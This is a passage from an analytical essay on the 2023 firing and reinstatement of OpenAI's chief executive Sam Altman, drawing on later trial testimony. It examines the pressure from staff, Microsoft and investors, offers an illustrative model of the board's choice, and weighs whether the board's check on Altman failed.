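*Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, another Business Insider report, combines the last two incidents by placing the launch of GPT-4 Turbo in India, but McCauley's deposition treats them as separate.

The claim about the legal department has the best support. Sutskever had heard it only from Murati and had not asked Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported. But Murati later testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a model to skip the review, and when a lawyer asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

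McCauley gave the broadest account, describing a "culture of lying and culture of deceit" that had spread from Altman to other leaders, and a crisis every few months. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said the nonprofit board could do its job only if management kept it informed, and the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Toner similarly denied that any single act had led to the firing. She listed concerns about Altman's honesty, his resistance to oversight, his manipulation of the board's processes and the complaints from two of his senior managers.

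In sworn testimony reported in *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026), Altman disputed the central charge, saying, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He put the dispute down partly to misunderstandings and said he had not known of some of the specific accusations. He also criticised how the directors had removed him and called the events an "incredible betrayal".

Misunderstanding could reasonably explain some of the evidence. Executives often hear what they hope to hear from a chief executive who dislikes conflict, and Sutskever's examples of lying included Altman telling him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Misunderstanding is a weaker explanation for the alleged false report of what the lawyers had said. The complaints about ChatGPT and the startup fund do not depend on anyone having lied. A board that learns about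 its company's most important product from social media has a problem with its chief executive, whatever his intentions. None of this shows that Altman was planning anything dangerous with OpenAI's technology, and Murati, who supplied much of the material, wanted him to remain chief executive.

### Thursday 16 November to Saturday 18 November

On Thursday 16 November, Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes the document from the trial exhibits. The vote was four to none, and Altman and Brockman neither took part nor knew it was coming. Sutskever later called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters.

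The directors told Altman he was fired at about noon Pacific time on Friday, on a video call he took in Las Vegas, where he had gone for the Grand Prix. Shortly afterwards, they told Brockman that he was being removed as chair and from the board but could stay on as president. They then published a short announcement on OpenAI's website, with almost no warning to Microsoft.

The directors explained the firing in one sentence of the announcement. After a review, they had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this hindered the board in doing its job. They gave no examples and did not mention ChatGPT, the startup fund or the safety board, so neither the staff nor the public could judge how serious the lack of candour was.

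Brockman resigned from the company within hours. Pachocki, the director of research, and two other senior researchers followed him. McCauley said that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". Sutskever defended the decision at an all-staff meeting, but he had badly misjudged how his colleagues would react. He said in his deposition that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way".

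By Saturday the directors were discussing Altman's return. Investors including Thrive Capital, which was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares, wanted him back, and so did OpenAI's senior managers. That day, news outlets reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and let him return, but a deadline passed without a deal.

In one meeting after the firing, the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the company's mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent with the mission, and he thought she had put it even more directly. Her answer is a defensible reading of the Charter, because the directors owed their duty to humanity and not to the company's survival. Sutskever, who had voted with Toner and two other directors on Thursday to fire Altman, said he could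 imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but at that point his answer was "definitely" no.

### The discussed merger with Anthropic

That weekend, the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. Sutskever thought the proposal came on Saturday, or possibly Sunday. He did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her, but he remembered her telling the other directors about it on a call. A second call followed with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela. According to Sutskever, they were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very soon after they began.

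Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea and said the other directors were "a lot more supportive", with Toner seeming the most supportive. After the deposition came out, Toner publicly wrote that she had not made the call happen and that she disagreed with his recollection that the other directors supported a merger, according to the Marketing AI Institute. She did not deny that the call took place.

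A merger under Amodei would have replaced one chief executive with another at the head of a larger company. It could also appeal to a board whose staff were threatening to leave, because Anthropic had its own researchers and experienced managers.

### Sunday 19 November

Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati, whom the board had put in charge two days before, pressed for a new board along with Kwon and Lightcap, and took steps to rehire Altman herself.

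Murati had asked the directors for a fuller justification and thought they had not followed a process that anyone could trust. Toner said that Murati had wanted the board to "legitimize" the decision before she would serve, and that "she didn't realize that she was the wind." Toner's complaint was that Murati could have supplied much of the justification herself, because her own reports had helped to persuade the board.

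Altman and Murati exchanged 78 text messages over about 14 hours from Sunday evening, which became some of the most quoted evidence at the trial. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the directors to agree on a new "configuration", but that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work. Later he asked whether things were going well or badly. "Sam this is very bad," Murati replied. The directors had told her why they thought he could not be chief executive, and they wanted someone else in place that night.

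Altman offered to walk away if that would help. He also asked why the board had spent the weekend saying it wanted him back. The directors had gone from dismissing him to negotiating their own resignations and then back to dismissal. In a statement that Sunday, they defended the firing as "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI" and said that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. This explanation was clearer than Friday's but still gave no examples. Murati told Nadella that she was not putting her name to the statement.

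The directors had trouble finding a successor. Nat Friedman, the former head of the software platform GitHub, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, reportedly turned them down. The board then appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder and former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch, as OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Murati described him to Altman as "rando twitch guy". Shear promised to investigate how the board had handled the firing, and soon said publicly that the directors had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety.

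### Monday 20 November

Within hours of Shear's appointment, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. Pachocki and the other researchers who had resigned would join them, and Microsoft was ready to hire the rest of OpenAI's staff. Lightcap had calculated that compensating employees for their OpenAI shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's.

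Nadella denied at the trial that he demanded Altman's reinstatement. He testified that Microsoft wanted clarity from the board and was preparing for the possibility that OpenAI's staff would leave. Murati seems to have seen his role as more active, since she had told Altman during the night that she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". Both accounts can be accurate, because Nadella could put pressure on the board without demanding anything if he made it easy for OpenAI's entire staff to leave.

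The staff then sent the board a letter threatening to quit and join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors resigned. The usual count is 745 signatures from about 770 employees, or 97 percent, while Field puts the final number at more than 750. The signatories wrote that the way the directors had dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board had jeopardised their work. They also objected to the board replacing Murati, whose name came first on the list. Altman had texted her to ask whether it was time to send the letter, and she had answered that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors did not care if everyone quit and just did not want his "hand on agi".

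Not everyone who signed the letter did so out of confidence in Altman. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, signed because she expected her colleagues to end up at Microsoft otherwise and thought Microsoft would care less about safety.

Sutskever signed too. He publicly apologised for his part in the board's actions, three days after defending them to the staff. Murati messaged Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were close to getting the board to resign, and Scott asked, "For real this time?"

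In his deposition, Sutskever said he withdrew his support for the firing because "I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed." At the trial he called his vote to bring Altman back "a Hail Mary", an American football term for a desperate last throw. Musk's lawyer asked whether Sutskever had feared for his shares, then worth about $4 billion, and he said he was not concerned about losing them. That cannot be verified, but his stated reason fits his answer to Toner about the mission and the fact that he never withdrew his criticisms of Altman. He still thought Altman was a bad chief executive, but now believed that firing him would do more harm than keeping him.

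Even after his reversal, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were three of the four remaining directors and could have kept Shear in the job. But they would then have been running a company that nearly all its employees had threatened to leave.

### The agreement

OpenAI announced an agreement in principle late on Tuesday 21 November, and by Wednesday Altman was chief executive again. Brockman returned as president. The board that had dismissed Altman voted to reinstate him, so his return was formally its own decision.

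| Person | Position before the firing | Position under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive and director | Chief executive, without a board seat |
| Greg Brockman | President and chair of the board | President, without a board seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist and director | Off the board |
| Helen Toner | Director | Off the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Director | Off the board |
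| Adam D'Angelo | Director | Director |
| Bret Taylor | None | Chair of the board |
| Lawrence Summers | None | Director |

Only D'Angelo kept his seat. Summers was an economist and a former US treasury secretary. The three men formed an interim board, which was to appoint a larger one.

Taylor was the candidate Altman had favoured during the deadlock earlier in the year. Press reports that weekend said he was also on a list of possible directors drawn up by OpenAI's investors. McCauley told Musk's lawyers that she had doubted whether Taylor could make decisions about Altman impartially. She knew less about Summers. One of those lawyers, Marc Toberoff, said that Nadella had been instrumental in choosing the new board. Altman's message about D'Angelo's "configuration" shows at least that Altman and Nadella had rejected an earlier version. The agreement did not give Microsoft a seat.

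Altman gave up three things. He and Brockman lost their seats on the board, so for the time being he could not vote on his own supervision. He had insisted that every director who voted against him resign, but he accepted that D'Angelo would stay. He had also wanted the board to clear him of wrongdoing as a condition of returning, but he agreed instead to an internal investigation of his conduct.

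Taylor and Summers took charge of that investigation and hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. Altman, whose behaviour was being examined, had himself proposed one of the two for the board. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt the independence of either.

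## Why could the board not make its decision hold?

Nobody overruled the directors who dismissed Altman. No court blocked them, and shareholders had no vote to use against them. Even after Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner held three of the four remaining votes. They could have kept Shear, filled the empty seats with people who agreed with them, and stopped negotiating.

The directors had formal control throughout but gave in because other people had made refusing look too damaging. The directors had made it easier for some of those people to do this.

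### The employees

The staff's threat to leave was powerful because the directors needed engineers to keep ChatGPT running and researchers to build anything new. Without them, the directors would still have controlled OpenAI's name, contracts and model files, but little else. The workforce was replaceable over a longer period, but the directors had only days. OpenAI did add nearly 1,000 employees in the following year, though it recruited them as a thriving company with its leadership intact.

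Many employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI was preparing a tender offer that would let employees sell their shares to investors. Thrive Capital was to lead the purchase at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. OpenAI's shares did not trade on any exchange, so staff had few other chances to sell them. Press reports at the time warned that the firing had put the sale at risk. The sale went ahead after Altman returned.

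Lightcap estimated that staff shares, excluding Sutskever's, were worth $25 billion. Split equally among about 770 people, that would be about $32 million each. The real holdings were surely very unequal, and a recent recruit may have had little to sell. But even a small fraction of that average was a lot for an employee to risk for directors who would not explain what they were doing.

This evidence is circumstantial. It establishes a motive, but nobody has shown how many people acted on it. Employees could also have signed out of loyalty to Altman or anger at the directors. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, written during the crisis, suggests another reason: ChatGPT's success had made the nonprofit an afterthought to employees. If so, they would have seen the directors as outsiders interfering with a successful company.

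Some people probably signed the letter because their colleagues had. The blogger Zvi writes in *OpenAI #8* that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who did not sign, later reported pressure to sign. Aschenbrenner agreed that the directors should resign but objected that the letter did not call for an independent board to replace them. Toner has also said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman.

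That kind of pressure grows as more people sign. When 400 of 770 people have signed, someone who has not is one of 370. By the time 745 had signed, only about 25 were left, few enough for colleagues to know who they were. Zvi also points out how many non-signers might be gone within six months of such a letter, and what the remaining staff would conclude from that. Those departures are weak evidence about why anyone signed in November, since they came later and some people may have left because they disliked the company's direction.

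Rosie Campbell's signature is the clearest example of one that did not express confidence in Altman. Campbell, a safety researcher, told the jury that she understood Altman's return to be "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate", according to a Business Insider report reposted by Sarkari Forms. She feared that her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft.

Campbell's reasoning could apply to someone who would gladly have worked for a new chief executive. An employee who expects everyone else to leave gains little from being willing to stay, and may as well support whatever keeps the group together. Each person who signs for this reason makes the next more confident that everyone is leaving, so a workforce could produce a nearly unanimous letter even if a large minority had no strong feelings about Altman. Campbell was one witness, called by Musk's lawyers, and nobody knows how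 many of her colleagues thought as she did.

### Microsoft

Any rich technology company could have offered jobs to 770 people, but Microsoft already had the computers and a licence to the technology, so they could carry on with much the same work there.

According to Piedmont Exedra's account of Nadella's testimony, Microsoft supplied OpenAI with $13 billion, custom supercomputers and cloud computing. In return, it received OpenAI's know-how and what the parties called an exclusive licence to sell products based on the technology, although OpenAI could sell its own. Microsoft could also place 20 of its employees inside OpenAI and take part in "major decisions" that affected its commercial use of the technology, but none of these rights gave it a vote on who ran the company.

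The licence mattered most if OpenAI fell apart. The directors could normally expect departing staff to leave the technology behind, but the staff's new employer, Microsoft, would already have had access to much of it. Nadella told a podcast interviewer around the time of the crisis that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". When Musk's lawyer read this back to him at the trial, Nadella answered that he had been talking about the technology, and that Microsoft would still have a position in the AI under development if OpenAI imploded. "It all just doesn't disappear," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

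Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University, told Confino during the crisis that the board had "basically handed their IP to Microsoft on a platter". That slightly overstates the loss, because Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI, and the directors decided what counted as AGI. But that restriction would have protected very little once the people capable of building AGI worked for Microsoft.

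Computing power is a less certain source of pressure. Confino called the ability to withhold it Microsoft's trump card, and OpenAI could not have trained new models or served its customers without Microsoft's machines. But there is no sign that Nadella threatened to cut off OpenAI's access. He testified that he tried to reassure Microsoft's customers that their services would continue.

Cutting OpenAI off would also have hurt Microsoft, which made the threat less believable. Nadella described the investment as a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own researchers. In testimony reported by GeekWire, he said Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". But the directors still had to consider that a new chief executive would need more machines from Microsoft, and Nadella had sided with Altman.

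How much this mattered depends on what the directors thought OpenAI was for. According to The Mendocino Voice, Campbell accepted under cross-examination that commercial AI products needed computing on this scale, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". A board willing to run a small research charity would have had much less to fear from Microsoft, but it would also have had to abandon OpenAI's plan, followed since 2019, to influence AGI by being among the first to build it.

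The job offer is the best-documented part of Microsoft's pressure. Court documents show that Nadella had Microsoft's lawyers drawing up papers for a new company to house departing staff by Saturday 18 November, the day after the firing and two days before the employees sent their letter. He also acknowledged offering to pay up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft, according to *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026). That is more than twice Microsoft's total investment commitments to OpenAI. It is also the amount Lightcap had calculated for the employees' shares, including Sutskever's, so staff could have moved to Microsoft without losing the value of their shares. It is unclear whether most signatories knew about the figure.

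Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" on how the directors could best serve the nonprofit's mission. She said it made the employees' threats much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back, as Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. This is unusually direct evidence of why the board gave way, because it comes from one of the directors who did. Toner has a reason to emphasise outside pressure over the board's own mistakes. But her account fits the dates and common sense, since people are more willing to quit when another job is waiting.

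Nadella said he made the offer for a different reason, to keep Altman and the staff from starting their own company or joining a competitor such as Google or Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he told the court. He also said he was trying to help the board "get control of their own employees". The first explanation is believable, but the second is less convincing because an open offer to hire every employee makes it harder for a board to keep any of them. Nadella may have meant the offer only as insurance, but it weakened the directors as much as a deliberate threat would have.

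Nadella's messages show that by Tuesday his influence extended to the choice of new directors. In a group text, Altman was discussing candidates with Nadella, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and its chief technology officer Kevin Scott. Scott answered one name with a "strong, strong no". GeekWire examined an unredacted version, which shows that the candidate was Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business. Nadella acknowledged in court that he objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, even though they would have been governing a charity.

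That evening, Altman proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. Smith thought Summers was "too risky a proposition". Altman said he would accept Summers to save the company, and asked the Microsoft executives, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night.

Microsoft did not get everything it wanted, since Summers joined the board despite Smith's doubts. Nadella also testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Legally, it could have, and Taylor made a similar point at the trial when he said the outgoing board had technically appointed the new one. But Altman was checking with Microsoft before he settled with the directors, which suggests he thought the agreement needed Microsoft's approval.

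### The other investors

The people who designed OpenAI's governance had prepared most carefully for pressure from investors. McCauley testified that when she joined the board in 2018 she saw an organisation "structured to resist pressure from investors". Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global reportedly joined Thrive in trying to bring Altman back, but they could not remove any directors.

Investors did have some informal influence. Confino reported that the investor Marc Andreessen posted cryptic messages about the dispute, and thought investors might withhold promised money, depending on the terms of their original deals. Karen Brenner, who teaches law and business at New York University, told Confino that investors had little formal say in OpenAI's governance but "have a lot to say because they provide the capital".

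Investors had power because OpenAI would need more money. The money they had already invested gave them very little power, because they could not take it back. A former employee described the company to Platformer as "a money incinerator", and ChatGPT was not close to making a profit. A new chief executive would soon have had to ask investors for billions, just after the board had dismissed the company's best fundraiser without warning them.

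That was a serious long-term problem, but it does not explain why the directors gave way within five days, since a board can run short of money for months before it has to give in. There is also little evidence that investors influenced the directors directly, and most of it comes from press reports of what the firms wanted. Toner's account of how the board's thinking changed was about Microsoft and the staff.

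The investors' most immediate influence was through the employees. Thrive was the lead buyer in the tender offer, so staff had reason to fear that the sale of their shares depended on a firm that wanted Altman back. Although OpenAI had denied its investors a vote, the value of its employees' stake depended on them.

### The directors' own conduct

The directors never gave the staff a reason they could judge. In their announcement, they said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid". Sutskever told employees that the removal was necessary to make sure OpenAI built AGI that benefits all of humanity. Lightcap ruled out misconduct and any problem with finances, business, safety or security, and attributed the removal to "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". Shear then said that the removal was not about a specific disagreement over safety. Platformer concluded that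 these statements all but exonerated Altman.

Lightcap wanted Altman back, and Shear had just arrived, so neither was a good source for the directors' reasons. But the directors stayed silent, so nobody corrected them. Shear reportedly could not get a full explanation either, and threatened to leave if he didn't get one. If the board could not satisfy the chief executive it had just chosen, it had little chance of persuading 770 people who had worked for Altman.

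The directors had better reasons for this silence than critics often allow. Their case consisted of many separate incidents, and people tend to judge such a case by its weakest example. Much of their evidence came from Murati, whom they had just put in charge, and publishing it could have exposed her. Sutskever had not checked most of what she told him, so a detailed statement might have contained errors, which Altman's allies would have found. Still, the directors could have published the complaints about ChatGPT and the startup fund, which they knew about first-hand.

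The directors had also done little to prepare the people whose cooperation they needed. Toner testified that they did not let Altman or Brockman give their side, did not look at either man's personnel file, and took no advice from Microsoft, other investors or customers, according to Lopatto (2026), who reported from the trial for The Verge. Nadella learned of the firing about a minute before the public did. He told the court that the board's handling of it was "amateur city", that he never got a clear reason from the directors, and that he suspected "jealousies" among the people involved.

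Altman testified that he also warned the directors, telling them that announcing his dismissal in a blog post would throw everything into chaos and that "this is a terrible way to execute it". They answered that it was too late to stop, Lopatto reported. Altman was hardly a neutral adviser, but his prediction of chaos was correct.

The directors had some reason to be confident, because senior executives had complained to them about Altman. They reportedly inferred that the leadership team would support them, but they had mistaken the complaints for a wish to see him removed. They were ready for criticism from investors and the press, and were surprised when it came from inside the company.

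Murati was the most damaging example. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, and the directors made her interim chief executive without making sure that she would defend their decision. According to The Verge (2026), she stayed in touch with Altman over the next three days and repeatedly messaged Nadella, who replied much less often. Any interim chief would have needed to keep Microsoft calm and talk to Altman, but she was also telling Altman what the directors planned and hoping for help to reverse their decision.

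The directors then weakened their position by changing course. On Saturday they discussed resigning and bringing Altman back, and on Sunday they refused and hired Shear. By the time the staff sent their letter, everyone knew that the board had already come close to giving in under much less pressure. Meanwhile, Altman was getting advice from lawyers, from the communications consultant Chris Lehane, and from Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky.

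Sutskever's reversal badly damaged the remaining directors' case, though they still had a majority. Of the four directors who fired Altman, only Sutskever worked at OpenAI, so without him the other three had no one inside the company to speak for them. The researchers knew and respected him, and he had written the document accusing Altman of lying. Once he had apologised and signed the letter, the staff had good reason to think that even Altman's main accuser no longer believed the firing was worth the harm it was doing.

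### An illustration of the directors' choice

A simple model shows how the threat to leave could persuade directors to reverse their decision even if they still thought it was right. The numbers are invented and represent value to OpenAI's mission as the directors might see it, rather than money.

Suppose the company is worth 100 to the mission if all the staff stay under a new chief executive, and 30 if Altman returns. If everyone leaves for Microsoft, the mission loses 40, because the same people would build the same technology for a company with no duty to humanity. The directors would much rather keep the staff without Altman, but they would take him back to avoid losing everyone.

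Let *s* be the share of staff who would actually stay if the board held firm. If each person counts equally, holding firm is worth 100*s* − 40(1 − *s*), or 140*s* − 40. This exceeds 30, the value of taking Altman back, only when *s* is greater than one half. If 60 percent stay, holding firm is worth 44 and the board should hold firm. If 40 percent stay, it is worth 16 and the board should take Altman back, even though it still believes it was right to fire him.

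The directors did not know *s* and could not infer it from the letter. If every signatory had meant the threat, only about 25 of 770 people would have stayed, and holding firm would have been worth roughly −35. But signing did not bind anyone to leave and had very little downside. Signing made sense even for people who would never have gone to Microsoft, as long as they preferred Altman's return and thought a bigger threat would bring him back.

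To keep more than half the staff, the board needed 386 people to stay. Even if all 25 who had not signed stayed, 361 of the 745 signatories, or about 48 percent, would have had to be bluffing. This is possible, given the peer pressure and Campbell's reasons, but counting on it would have been a big risk to the company.

There may also have been no fixed value of *s* to discover. A researcher's decision to stay depends partly on whether she expects her colleagues to stay, so the same workforce could produce a high or a low *s*, depending on how many people its members expected to leave. The letter and Microsoft's offer both made people expect departures, so they could have lowered *s* without changing anyone's opinion of Altman.

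The answer also depends heavily on how bad it would be to lose everyone. The model above puts this at −40, but Toner had told the executives that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission. A director who agreed might give the company's closure a value of zero or more. Keeping the other two numbers the same, the share needed falls quickly:

| Value to the mission if everyone leaves | What the directors might be assuming | Share of staff who must stay |
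|---|---|---|
| −40 | The team moves to Microsoft and continues there | More than 50 percent |
| −10 | The staff scatter among several companies | More than 36 percent |
| 0 | Closing OpenAI does neither harm nor good | More than 30 percent |
| 10 | Closing OpenAI does some good, perhaps by slowing the race to AGI | More than 22 percent |
| 30 | Closing OpenAI is as good as Altman's return | Any share above zero |

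Above 30, the directors should refuse even if they expect every employee to leave. A threat to destroy the company cannot sway directors who reason this way.

But Microsoft's offer made it much harder to hold that view. Closing OpenAI can slow or scatter the work only if the team breaks up. Because Microsoft had jobs, computers and a licence ready, closing the company would probably have moved its research out of the nonprofit's control. The offer therefore made employees more willing to leave and made their departure worse for the mission. This may be what Toner meant when she said it changed the board's calculus.

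Each concession Altman made also gave the directors more reason to settle. If his agreement to stay off the board and accept an investigation raised the value of his return from 30 to 50, refusing would have made sense only if more than 64 percent of the staff stayed.

The model weights every employee equally, but losing the hundred who understood the most advanced models could have been worse than losing three hundred others. The directors may also have disagreed about every number. And a board that gives way once may find it harder to dismiss anyone later, so the directors should have subtracted that drawback of Altman's return from the 30.

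### Which of these problems would another board have faced?

The directors could clearly have avoided several mistakes, even though they needed secrecy before the vote. They had only the four votes they needed, so they could not risk Altman finding out and winning one of the four over. News of a call to Nadella a day early might have reached Altman within the hour. But they could still have written a fuller statement to release afterwards, found a successor who had firmly agreed to serve, and planned what to tell Microsoft and the senior researchers on Friday afternoon. They could also have decided beforehand whether they were prepared to lose most of the staff. Their behaviour on Saturday suggests that they had not decided this.

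Any other board that dismissed Altman that month would have faced employees who stood to lose money if his removal stopped a planned share sale. It would also have depended on Microsoft for computing power, and Microsoft could lawfully hire the staff and use much of the technology. Like the actual board, it could have dismissed the chief executive but not easily directed him from day to day. Directors in that position may put off acting until the dispute is too serious for anything milder than dismissal.

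These conditions resulted from earlier choices. OpenAI had decided to pay its staff partly in equity and to rely on one company for computing, and the board had let those arrangements stand. It could have asked for a second supplier, or for a term in the Microsoft contract that restricted mass hiring. Microsoft might have refused, and staff would certainly have disliked it, but by November 2023 it was too late to try.

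It is hard to say whether a well-run dismissal of Altman would have held. Platformer's view at the time, that the board "was never going to win a fight with him" however well it communicated, may be too pessimistic. In the illustration, the directors needed only about half the staff to stay, and at least one signatory later changed their mind after learning more. A clear explanation on the first day, from a successor who believed it, could have kept some people from signing and made the rest less certain that everyone else would leave. But it would have done nothing about the tender offer, and Nadella would still have had billions of dollars at stake in keeping Altman's team together. Better preparation would probably have given the directors more time and a better settlement, and perhaps a modest chance of keeping Altman out.

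OpenAI's staff have continued to use their collective influence. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, October 2026) draws on internal messages to describe how staff won a dispute with Brockman that began with a company blog post on AI policy.

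## Did the check on Altman fail, or did another check work?

In March 2024 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Altman whether he trusted himself with the power that would come from building AGI first. Altman gave the answer he had planned, that neither he nor anyone else should have total control over OpenAI or AGI. He then admitted that the directors could legally fire him but "in practice, it didn't quite work", which he called "its own kind of governance failure". According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he also conceded that it was now harder to look someone in the eye and say the board could just fire him.

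Not everyone who has studied the crisis agrees with him. Some think the directors had a sound power and wasted it, while others think the staff were right to stop them. Altman may also have lost more than he appears to have.

### How Altman has explained it

Altman told Fridman that he did not resist at first because he saw the firing as the will of the board, though he thought it was a bad decision. He said he later "clearly did fight it" and believed he could defend that. He didn't explain how in that answer, but he had said earlier in the interview that two directors phoned him on Saturday morning to discuss his return. Someone who negotiates after directors invite him back isn't defying them. But Altman told Bloomberg in January 2025 that he had agreed to return only if the whole board quit, and that he wished he had taken a different approach. McCauley had also heard reports that Altman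 and Brockman were phoning employees about a coup, which fits poorly with Altman's claim that he did not resist at first.

He also told Fridman that he did not want super-voting control of OpenAI and never had. This was consistent with what he had said before the crisis, but he had just returned to his job without any votes, so he gave up very little by declining extra ones.

At other times, Altman has emphasised the board's authority. At Davos in January 2024 he said, "The board did have all of the power there." *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was ‘wild’* (Pringle, 2024) reports that Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice president, interrupted to say that pressure from employees led to his return. Altman added that the body overseeing him needed "some accountability too".

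A year later, in his essay *Reflections*, Altman described the crisis as "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". He also told Bloomberg that he had tried to get several directors off the board over what he saw as conflicts of interest, and that they were unhappy with how he went about it. The blogger Zvi quotes both texts at length in *OpenAI #10* and strongly disputes Altman's claim that OpenAI's governance came out stronger.

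Musk's lawyer played the podcast clip to the jury in May 2026. Under later questioning by OpenAI's own lawyer, Altman clarified that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed a new board (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). That accurately describes the formal steps, but the board's legal authority to take them doesn't show whether it had any real alternative.

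### The case that the check failed

*Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* recalls that Altman had spent 2023 telling governments and the media that the board could restrain him. "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad," Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about threats to humanity's survival, told Wired for the article that November. He thought that if the board had always been powerless, it was probably good for people to find out. The check failed, because a safeguard against a particular person has to work even when that person objects to it.

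Six months later, Toner and McCauley drew the broader conclusion that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", though they had joined the board "cautiously optimistic" that OpenAI could be a model for others. They argued that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI, because it began as a charity and the charity stayed in charge. In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* (2024), they called on governments to start regulating immediately. They also thought Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff were bad signs, according to *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted to govern* (2024).

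Their argument relies on OpenAI being close to the best case, which is doubtful. OpenAI had unusually strong protection against investors, but it also paid its staff in equity and depended on one supplier for computing. A company with a less impressive charter, researchers paid only in salary and two suppliers might have held out longer. The dispute also began mainly over Altman's lack of candour, not over profit, so profit incentives better explain why people resisted the firing than why it happened.

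An unsigned article in the Harvard Law Review, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, explains how those incentives could have worked. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use "amoral drift" to describe how market pressure, in their case from shareholders in public companies, leads companies to abandon social commitments. The article argues that OpenAI guarded against shareholders but gave equity to a more dangerous group, "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who stand to gain enormously from future profits and provide something the company cannot do without. Engineers and a computing supplier can stop the company's work, which gives them more leverage than unhappy shareholders, who can complain or sell their shares.

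Equity also changes which risks employees prefer. Someone paid only a salary may lose the job if a gamble fails and gains little if it succeeds, and so has reason to favour caution, while someone with shares can become rich if it succeeds. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion between one employee share sale and the next, which made each dollar of stock worth about $2.80 if the number of shares stayed roughly the same. The article presents its account of the crisis as speculation. It explains why staff had reason to protect the company's growth, but people who liked Altman or distrusted the directors would have signed the same letter.

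### The case that the directors misused a sound power

If the directors lost because they were bad at using their power, the crisis is weak evidence of what better directors could do. Governance experts told Fortune (2023) during the crisis that OpenAI's approach to governance was a mess, whether or not Altman deserved to be fired. In the staff letter, as quoted by Fan and Nguyen, employees said the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". Altman told Fridman that the old board had few experienced members. The employees and Altman were hardly neutral, but even people who agreed with the directors would find it hard to defend their failure to explain themselves.

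Zvi is one of those people. He calls the board's silence its fatal mistake. In *OpenAI #12*, he argues that OpenAI could easily have continued under another chief executive if events had gone differently and Altman "had not threatened to blow up OpenAI". That condition concedes a great deal. If a board can remove a chief executive only when he chooses not to fight, it has formal control and little else. (Altman denies the description and says he was holding the company together.)

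Bad execution is also an easy explanation for any failed dismissal. To test that explanation, someone would have to say in advance what a competent board would do, and another board would have to do it against similar resistance. Nobody has run that test at a leading AI company.

David Shrier, a professor at Imperial College Business School who has sat on several technology company boards, called the crisis "a colossal failure of governance" but did not blame only the individuals. He thought OpenAI had become too large and complex for its directors to oversee. He told Wired that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in six weeks, which gave the board little time to meet.

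Directors with more expertise would help, but they would still know less than the people they oversee. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, points out that a founder who works on a technology every day has information that an equally qualified outsider lacks. Founders can advise the board, but directors who suspect a founder's motives may reject good advice and block a harmless product. OpenAI's directors complained mainly that the chief executive made this information gap worse by withholding information. The directors made serious mistakes, but the power to remove a chief executive is not very reliable if only unusually skilled directors can use it.

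### The case that staff and partners checked the board

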